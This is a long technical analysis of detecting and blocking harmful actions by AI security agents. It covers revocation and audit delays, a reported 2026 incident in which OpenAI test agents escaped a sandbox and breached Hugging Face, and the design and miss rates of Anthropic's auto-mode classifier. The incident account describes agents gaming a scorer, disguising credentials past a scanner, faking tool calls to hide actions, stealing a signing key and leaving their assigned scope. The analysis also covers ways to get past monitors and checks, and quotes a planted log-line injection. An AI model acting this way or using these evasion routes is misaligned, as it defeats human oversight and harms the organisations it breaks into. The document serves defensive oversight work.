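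A security agent often has an application's identity rather than a person's, and continuous access evaluation covers even less for applications. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, a common interface to Microsoft's cloud services. The developer has to opt in, and managed identities, which Azure maintains on a program's behalf, don't qualify. Where the feature applies, an administrator can mark the application as compromised and Entra then revokes its access, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes. The administrator needs a separate policy to stop the application from signing in again.

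AWS has a similar problem. A program that takes on a role, which is a set of permissions, gets credentials that last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses, according to AWS. An administrator can end access sooner by denying all permissions to the role's existing sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this affects everyone using the role, but not someone who takes it on again afterwards. Each agent should therefore have its own role, so that stopping the agent doesn't also stop another program, such as a backup job. The administrator should also remove the agent's right to take on the role before ending its sessions, or the agent could sign back in and carry on.

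Some other ways of removing access are slower still. A change to an account's group membership can take up to a day to take effect in Microsoft's services. Entra can't end browser sessions that an application issues itself, so the application has to end them. If the company runs the agent on its own machines, the quickest measure is to stop the program that sends the tool calls. Revoking the tokens is still worthwhile in case the agent has left a copy somewhere.

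Undoing a mistaken suspension also takes time. After an administrator re-enables a user's account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

### A leak that takes 40 seconds

Suppose a security agent sends a 5 GB archive of customer records to the wrong address over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. A byte has eight bits, so the transfer takes:

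5 × 8 ÷ 1 = 40 seconds

Suppose also that the audit needs five minutes for log delivery, five for the scheduled rule to run and ten for triage. An analyst recognises the leak after 20 minutes and stops the agent immediately, but the last byte left 19 minutes and 20 seconds earlier. Halving every stage would still leave the audit more than nine minutes late.

The next table replaces the assumed delays with documented ones where they exist. It uses Sentinel's near-real-time rules in both cases and still assumes ten minutes for triage. It leaves out any wait for a collector and assumes that somebody immediately decides to stop the agent. The last stage takes from zero to 60 minutes because the agent's token may be about to expire or just issued.

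| Stage | Assumed | AWS records | Microsoft 365 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and ingestion | 5 min | about 5 min on average | 60 to 90 min |
| Rule schedule | 5 min | 2 to 3 min | 2 to 3 min |
| Triage (assumed) | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| **Detection delay** | 20 min | 17 to 18 min | 72 to 103 min |
| End of access, if the token has to expire | 0 min | 0 to 60 min | 0 to 60 min |
| **Total** | 20 min | 17 to 78 min | 72 to 163 min |

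The assumed detection delay was slightly too long for AWS and far too short for Microsoft 365. Neither correction matters for the 5 GB archive, which was gone before the first record arrived. An audit can limit a longer leak, however, and the delay then affects how much data is lost. If the agent kept sending data at the same speed until its access ended, it would send 150 GB in 20 minutes and about 1.2 terabytes in 163 minutes.

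An audit is more useful when an agent has lowered a defence, if the analyst restores the protection on recognising the mistake. At the invented rate used earlier, one intrusion attempt every ten hours, the chance that an intruder gets in first is about 3% if detection takes 20 minutes, about 16% if it takes 103 minutes, and 53% with the overnight delay on the file server.

### What a later review does better

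An audit can use more computation than a blocking check because it doesn't hold up the action. A blocking check that spent two minutes on each of the agent's 300 daily changes would add ten hours of waiting a day. An audit could spend as long on each change and also read the whole session around it.

OpenAI runs this kind of audit on its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. The monitor has access to the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. It labels suspicious sessions by category and severity and passes them to people.

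The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 produced a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

The reviews also helped OpenAI find the causes of incidents. In one session, after being refused access, an agent tried several workarounds before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that the agent's instructions had encouraged this and changed the wording. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A check that only refused the forbidden request would have left the wording in place.

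OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic also went unmonitored, but across tens of millions of sessions, that could still mean thousands without review. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local set-ups, and security teams often build custom ones.

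The 30 minutes are counted from the end of the session, not from the action. If a session lasts eight hours and the agent deletes something in the tenth minute, the review may come 8 hours and 20 minutes after the deletion. Reviewing long sessions in parts as they run would shorten the wait. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says faster reviews would make the monitor more useful for security and could eventually let it check actions before they execute.

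### Pausing a session while it runs

In July 2026, OpenAI described a session monitor it had built for the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox. Many of the existing controls judged one action at a time and allowed it, refused it or asked the user for approval. These controls were not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. In OpenAI's example, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

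OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. A monitor that receives both the original instructions and the latest actions might catch actions that depart from those instructions, but a check that receives only one request can't.

If the session monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue. But a pause can interrupt a containment halfway through, while the attacker keeps working. A company that wants such a monitor for its security agent should decide in advance who answers alerts at night and keep any existing isolation in place during the pause.

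To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, the miss rate or the number of false alarms.

The original problem may not have come up in every replay, because the model makes different choices from one run to the next and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly. All the tasks came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

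How serious a miss is also depends on where the agent is working. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and connected to other machines under its owner's name without a good reason. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. OpenAI could treat this as minor inside its own research systems. If a penetration-testing agent did the same on a client's network, it might leave its agreed scope and break into a third party's computer.

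OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. That is a short period, and the statement came out before OpenAI's report on how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that month. OpenAI also doesn't say how quickly the monitor reacts, so readers can't tell whether it would have paused the session before the deletion on the file server or a minute afterwards.

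### When the agent can change the record

All these delays apply only if the record exists and is accurate. An agent with enough administrative access can undermine both without changing existing entries. An administrator can turn off Microsoft 365's audit log with a single command. In AWS, an administrator can narrow CloudTrail's settings so that the log still includes changes to accounts but omits deletions of individual files.

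A broken delivery path is less serious but can last for weeks. If CloudTrail can't reach the storage location, it retries delivery for 30 days. The missing records may eventually arrive, but too late for the audit to prevent any harm.

The usual protection is a separate, append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones until a set period has passed. The agent's account should have no administrative rights over the store, and the agent should not be able to get the credentials of anyone who does.

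Hashes can show whether anyone has altered a log. One common method computes the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here *H* is the function that produces the hash, and *n* is the entry's position in the log. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor can detect the change by comparing the latest hash with a copy stored elsewhere. Without that copy, someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes and hide the change. CloudTrail's validation feature shows whether its log files have changed since delivery.

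None of this can recover an entry that never reached the store. If an agent wipes a machine that uploads its logs once a minute, the entries since the last upload will be lost, including those for the agent's last actions. Azure Monitor's program on each machine sends a signal once a minute to show that it is running, so a rule can at least raise an alert when the signals stop. The signals continue if the agent turns off only the event log, so a second rule should look for machines that send signals but no events.

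An append-only store also preserves false entries, such as an agent's mistaken summary of what it deleted, so the auditor shouldn't rely on that summary alone. The auditor also needs a record from the system that received the request, and preferably another from a gateway, a program that forwards the agent's requests. If the gateway forwarded 300 changes and the receiving systems logged 296, someone should look for the other four.

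The records also have to still exist when someone needs them. Microsoft 365 keeps audit records for 180 days under most licences. An E5 licence extends this to a year for Entra, Exchange and SharePoint records. If a customer complains seven months after a document leaked, a company with 180-day retention may have no record left unless it kept its own copy.

An append-only store doesn't make the audit arrive any sooner. With the 5 GB archive, it could help the company identify the customers it has to notify, but their data would already be gone.

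## Late detection in practice: the incidents of 2026

An audit that takes two hours can still prevent harm if an agent spends days working up to the harmful act. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took days to do this. OpenAI received several warnings but didn't discover the worst of what the agents had done until July 20. By then they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

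The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. They had permission to attack only the software in their assigned tasks, much like penetration-testing agents with a narrow scope. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives UTC times for most of the events, so readers can work out when the company could have stopped the agents.

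### The warnings before the attack

The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared package server inside OpenAI that supplied the software they needed.

The first signs came during training in May. An agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents were also using the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both uses at about that time, but OpenAI's report mentions no action that followed.

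On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

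The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the server down late on July 4. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and scripts that let the agents run commands. They took the server offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. A rebuilt server was running early on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

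OpenAI had repaired the server without dealing with the behaviour. The company concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The research model had been in training while the board and the internet route were open, and its agents soon found another way to leave messages.

Ending the run on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face. It would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started on July 7 or later. Keeping the evaluations switched off on July 7 would have helped more directly.

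There was still time after July 7, because the agents took 76 and a half hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's data. Even the slowest audit in the previous section's table, which took 163 minutes, would have given more than three days' warning if it had raised an alert that somebody understood.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to an agent. Within 26 minutes, by 05:04, working credentials from Hugging Face's own systems were on the message board. An audit would have had to be very quick to prevent those credentials from being shared.

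At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker, a machine that processes datasets. Within 13 hours, agents had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, groups of machines managed together. They eventually ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, copied private datasets, and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network, and its internal messaging.

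Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. A language model sorts the company's security signals, and a link between several of them exposed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a later account quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company said it had to find the successful path among thousands of failed attempts. The last agent action came at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was almost 58 hours after the first confidential data had left.

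Hugging Face then revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. These steps restored its control of its systems but couldn't retrieve the private data and source code the agents had copied. The agents had also put some of the private data in public repositories, in at least one case after encrypting it.

Revoking credentials can also fail to end an agent's access if the agent has stolen the means to create new ones. On July 13, agents took the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key among files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. Revoking individual tokens then achieves little, because the agent can keep making more until somebody replaces the key.

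### The alert on July 19

OpenAI's report lists no alert between July 8 and July 19, by which time the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own cloud systems. At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server. At 14:43, agents stole tokens that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They then took over a machine and created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

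The attacks on OpenAI's systems that triggered this alert played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion even later, or from Hugging Face.

The link emerged on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack, according to the account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

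| From | To | Delay | What the agents did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices the message board, about May 26 | Alert, June 27 | About 32 days | Shared ways to reach the internet and took over the package server |
| Alert, June 27 | Package server offline, July 5 | 8 days | Ran their own scripts on the server and exchanged credentials |
| Evaluations resume, July 7 | First data taken from Hugging Face, July 11 | 3 to 4 days | Regained internet access and collected users' tokens |
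| First data taken, July 11, 04:38 | Last agent action at Hugging Face, July 13, 14:14 | 57 h 36 min | Gained administrative access and copied private data and code |
| First data taken, July 11, 04:38 | OpenAI's next alert, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 h 25 min | All of the above, then attacked OpenAI's cloud systems |
| Alert, July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI starts stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Read 956 secrets and created an administrator account |
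| First data taken, July 11 | Link to OpenAI found, July 20 | 9 days | All of the above |

A company can't stop an agent completely without a list of every place it runs. The full shutdown took longer than the timing of the last alert suggests. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the research model's family by July 23, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

### Three different failures

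OpenAI received no alert from July 11 to 13, while its agents were inside Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring systems failed the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs like these. Faster log delivery would not have helped, because nothing was monitoring for this behaviour.

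On June 27, responders received an alert and identified the message board, but they had no reason to treat it as serious. The agents' assigned job was to attack software, so a port sweep during ExploitGym could easily look like an overly aggressive test. Any company that lets an agent do penetration testing will have the same problem, because the agent's permitted work sets off the alerts that would normally reveal an intruder. Responders need to know the agent's scope and have a rule for who must stop the run when the agent leaves that scope.

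Attribution was slow as well. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, though it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Each company had part of the evidence: Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI had the agents' messages and the stolen credentials. OpenAI could have searched its records for contact with Hugging Face as soon as it read the announcement. That would have taken little effort and might have shortened attribution by three or four days.

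June 27, July 4, July 11 and July 19 all fell on a weekend, which may have made all this worse. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing played a part, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### What the agents knew and what they hid

The main outside evidence is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 session transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

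They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's own analysis supports this. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor reading it could easily have caught such remarks.

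In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had tried to disguise its actions by faking tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All of these cases were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts that METR read. Either way, the receiving machines' own records would be more reliable evidence.

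METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to sift the data, and couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

### Would a blocking check have stopped them?

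On July 9, OpenAI's preventive network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around them through the package server. The company deliberately left other safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. The incident therefore does not test whether blocking works better than auditing.

OpenAI nevertheless says the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It bases this claim on three kinds of tests, all of which it ran itself.

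OpenAI has filters that keep dangerous security tasks from reaching its models. In its evaluations, they would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers. This is weak evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, because ExploitGym asks for working attacks, and a filter that blocks every attack would have stopped the authorised test too. METR also thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its investigation and it didn't test them.

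Hugging Face had the opposite problem while responding to its attack. When its staff gave the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A false block like this can prolong an incident.

After the attack, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. OpenAI's report names this product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report doesn't give the actual rates, so readers can't tell how many attacks would remain among tens of thousands of runs.

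The most relevant test used auto-review, a blocking check in Codex. Before a tool call that needs extra permissions runs, a second model reads it and refuses it if it is risky or asks the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. The company doesn't give the number of sessions, the miss rate or the number of harmless calls flagged.

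"Most" may not be enough against persistent agents that share what works. Suppose a check stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 gets through is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The 90% figure is invented, and real attempts are not independent, because an agent learns from each refusal. A recorded session can't show what the agent would have tried next. But a refusal can also alert a person, and an early refusal on July 8 would have left three days to act.

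OpenAI plans to rely mainly on monitoring. It is extending the monitors that read models' written reasoning and tool calls so that they also cover training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is still building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

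The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of June 27 because it makes stopping the default when the responders are unsure. If the rule had been in force for the alert of July 19 and somebody had answered at once, the runs would have paused at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI also claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it describes no test of this claim. If the breach began at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have come at least five hours before the agents found the 14 tokens. A page that early could have prevented the intrusion, but only if the person who received it had stopped the runs.

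### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 concerned three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests were misconfigured and went back to April.

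The disclosure therefore came three to four months after the earliest of those tests. Anthropic may have detected some of the breaches sooner, so this is an upper limit on the detection delay. In one case a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Removing the package from the library prevents new installations, but the owners of those 15 systems still have to find out what it did.

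The intrusion into the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened on June 18 and was discovered in August, 44 to 74 days later. The government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion and at least 10 days after the discovery. These dates don't show whether an alert was missing or overlooked. They do show a further delay, between discovery and notification, that an internal audit leaves out. This delay matters because the owner of a system can't replace credentials or search for damage until it learns of the intrusion.

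## Building a check that runs before the action

A blocking check fails if the agent has another route to its target. Two days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's network controls blocked one of its agents from the internet, and the agent went through the package server instead. The design therefore starts with a place that every tool call has to pass through. The designer then chooses what information the check receives, whether a rule, a model or a person decides, and what happens if the action is rejected or no decision arrives.

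### Where to intercept the call

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares four places to put a blocking check. AARM is a proposed specification without test results, but the comparison shows what a company gives up with each choice.

| Place | What the check can tell about a call | How a call can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool and its exact arguments, but not the original request unless someone passes it on | A shell command or database connection that doesn't use the gateway |
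| Code inside the agent's own software | Almost everything, including the conversation | A bug or a forgotten route that calls the tool directly |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | Only low-level operations, such as opening a file or connecting to an address | A successful attack on the kernel, or work on an unmonitored machine |
| A hook in the service of the agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor passes on | Any action for which the vendor built no hook |

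An agent can hardly bypass a check in the kernel, but such a check can't distinguish an email with an invoice from an email with a customer list. Errico recommends kernel checks only as a second layer. A vendor's hook is a blocking check only if the vendor holds the action until the customer's system responds.

Security agents often have a command line, so a gateway alone leaves a large gap. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) closes this gap by removing the agent's direct access. In its design for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, the agent has no network route to the systems it manages, and separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. Kubernetes also applies a second set of rules to every request from an agent's account. These rules would still apply if the agent stole a token and got past the gateway. The paper reports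 no measurements, so the overhead is unknown.

A penetration-testing agent gains new routes with each break-in, so a network filter that allows traffic only to the agreed targets would limit it more reliably than a check on its commands.

### What information the check receives

The most detailed public account of a working blocking check describes auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

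According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they can be persuasive but false, as when an agent wrongly claims that the user has already approved something. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

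The company has since added facts that come from the software around the agent. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. A security agent's check could get its facts the same way. On the file server, it could look in the backup system for a copy of the accounts department's folder, instead of relying on the agent's opinion that the folder belonged to a thief.

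The check also has to judge what a command would do, because the command's wording can hide this. Under auto mode's instructions, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier must judge the program. It must also treat several commands joined together as one action.

A security agent often starts from an alert, whereas a coding agent starts from a user's message. Alerts contain quoted file names, email subjects and log lines, any of which an attacker may have written. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line containing an instruction for any agent reading it to shut down a shop's checkout. A check that treated the whole alert as the user's request might accept that line as permission for the shutdown. It is safer to give the check the analyst's instruction and a few fixed fields, without the quoted text.

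Delegation causes a similar problem. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the second receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work.

### Rules, models and people

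Fixed rules suit actions that nobody should take for any reason. Errico's examples include deleting a production database, one that customers depend on. A rule usually has to check a command's arguments as well as its name. Podala Narasimha points out that changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but setting it to zero takes the service down.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

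1. Built-in rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. Users can add rules of their own.
2. Claude Code can edit files inside the current project without asking the classifier.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

Some users had written very broad rules for the first tier, such as one that allows any Python program. A Python program can do almost anything, so auto mode suspends these rules while it is on. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

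The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model decides only whether to block the action, answering yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead. The few that are blocked go to a slower second stage, where the model receives the same material again, reasons about it step by step, and either confirms or lifts the block.

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, the classifier's instructions contained more than twenty block rules in four groups:

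- destroying data or sending it out, such as mass deletion of cloud storage
- weakening security, such as turning off logging
- trusting something without grounds, such as running code from an outside source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work, such as changing a shared resource

A short list of exceptions covers harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software the project already declares. The classifier checks the rules first, then the exceptions, and then whether the user asked for this particular action.

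The company later added hard denies, which the user's request can't override. Sending secrets or code outside is one of the actions they block. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Errico adds the option of deferring an action instead of allowing or blocking it. Errico's example is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, when the session doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the action is legitimate. The check then suspends the action until more information or a person is available. Deferring would also suit the case of the folder on the file server, since one query to the backup system could have shown whether the deletion was reversible.

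Some decisions should go to a person. In Podala Narasimha's scheme for production systems, an agent can read freely and propose changes for someone to review. It needs approval to make a change directly, and it can't delete anything. The approver sees who asked for the change, why, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. For the folder deletion, a useful preview would list the files with their owners and dates. An analyst would probably hesitate to delete spreadsheets that the accounts department had edited that afternoon.

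### Refusals, timeouts and failures

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than try to bypass the block. The agent usually finds one, so a false block normally leads to one more attempt. If every false block ended the session instead, long jobs would rarely finish.

An agent that can keep trying may also eventually get a harmful action past the check. Auto mode pauses after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and a person then has to answer the prompts. Customers can't change these limits. If the check missed 17% of harmful actions, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests, and each attempt were independent, an agent would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one of three harmful actions through. For an irreversible action, a company may prefer to call a person after the first refusal.

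Someone also needs to be alerted when an agent reaches the limit. In March, auto mode ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. That may be convenient for a programmer, but it's a poor default for a security agent at night, which could spend hours trying to find a command that passes the check. Stopping the agent and paging the analyst on duty would be safer.

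Podala Narasimha would also stop an agent that repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, such as one that keeps restarting a server when the fault lies in a database elsewhere. Each restart is permitted but makes the outage worse.

The check may also crash, lose its connection or take too long. Security engineers call a check "fail closed" if it refuses the action in these cases and "fail open" if it lets the action through. Errico requires products to offer refusal on timeout. Claude Code refuses an action if its classifier gives no verdict. It has a separate rule for commands that would delete something like a user's whole home directory. If nobody at the terminal responds to the prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. After three such prompts go unanswered, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately.

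When the check is down, refusing by default is right for deletions, which can wait, but bad for containment, because an intruder can keep copying files in the meantime. An intruder who knew this could try to crash the check first. A company can reduce the problem by writing a few fixed rules in advance, such as one that always lets the agent isolate an ordinary laptop. These rules work even when no model or person is available.

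### One approval for one command

An approval must apply only to the exact command the analyst was shown. If an analyst approves a request to delete the accounts department's folder, but the system records only that the agent may delete folders on the file server, the agent can delete other folders without new approval.

Podala Narasimha does this with a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. When the analyst approves, the gateway stores:

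*H*(tool, arguments), valid until time *T*

Just before running a command, the gateway computes its hash again. If a single character of the folder's path has changed, the hashes don't match and the gateway refuses. It also refuses after time *T*, when the approval expires. The gateway should cancel each approval after one use, or the agent could repeat the command until then.

The comparison has to happen in ordinary software, because a model can state a permission correctly and still pick the wrong action. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) describes a case in which four AI agents handled a request in sequence. The model correctly reported what the policy allowed but selected an action that didn't match, and the surrounding software rejected it. This was the only failure of its kind in 480 test cases, but a security agent that makes 300 changes a day would reach 480 in less than two days.

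Attackers can also forge the approval prompt. Errico cites research in which they did this, so that a person read one action and approved another. The hash prevents this only if the gateway builds the prompt from the same arguments that it hashes, rather than letting the agent describe the command.

An approval needs an expiry time because the system can change after the analyst has looked at it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes this gap for operations on cloud servers, where both the rules and the state of the system can change between the check and the execution. Suppose the analyst approves the folder's deletion at 02:15, but the server is busy and doesn't delete it until 06:45. An accountant may have saved a new file there at 06:30, but the hash still matches because the command hasn't changed. An approval that expired after five minutes would have forced the agent to ask again. For deletions,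 the gateway could also confirm that nobody has changed the folder since the preview.

Auto mode applies a similar principle to approvals that users give in conversation. To let the agent overwrite a project's history, a user has to name the branch, and a general "you can force-push" has no effect. Each approval normally covers only one action.

A prohibition is less secure if it is stated only in conversation. If the user says not to publish anything, the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do. Such a rule matters even more for a security agent working through a long incident than for a coding agent, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions in long sessions.

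### What auto mode blocks and misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overreaching actions by agents that employees had refused or reviewers had found later. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
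|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but misses become more frequent. This follows from the design, because the second stage can lift a block but can't catch anything that the first stage has let through. Let *r* be the share of correct blocks that the second stage lifts by mistake. For the overreaching actions:

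6.6% + 93.4% × *r* = 17%, so *r* ≈ 11%

For the worst irreversible actions, a company could skip the second stage and send every first-stage block to a person. At an 8.5% false-block rate, doing this for all 300 of the agent's daily changes would mean about 25 needless questions a day. If only ten of those changes were deletions, doing it just for deletions would mean less than one a day.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found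 no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A security agent could easily make the same error. An analyst who writes "get this server clean" may want the malware removed, but the agent may take it as permission to wipe the disk. A company can test its own check for this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests auto mode with 128 requests about running computer systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves out the target, how far the effects may reach, or how risky the action is.

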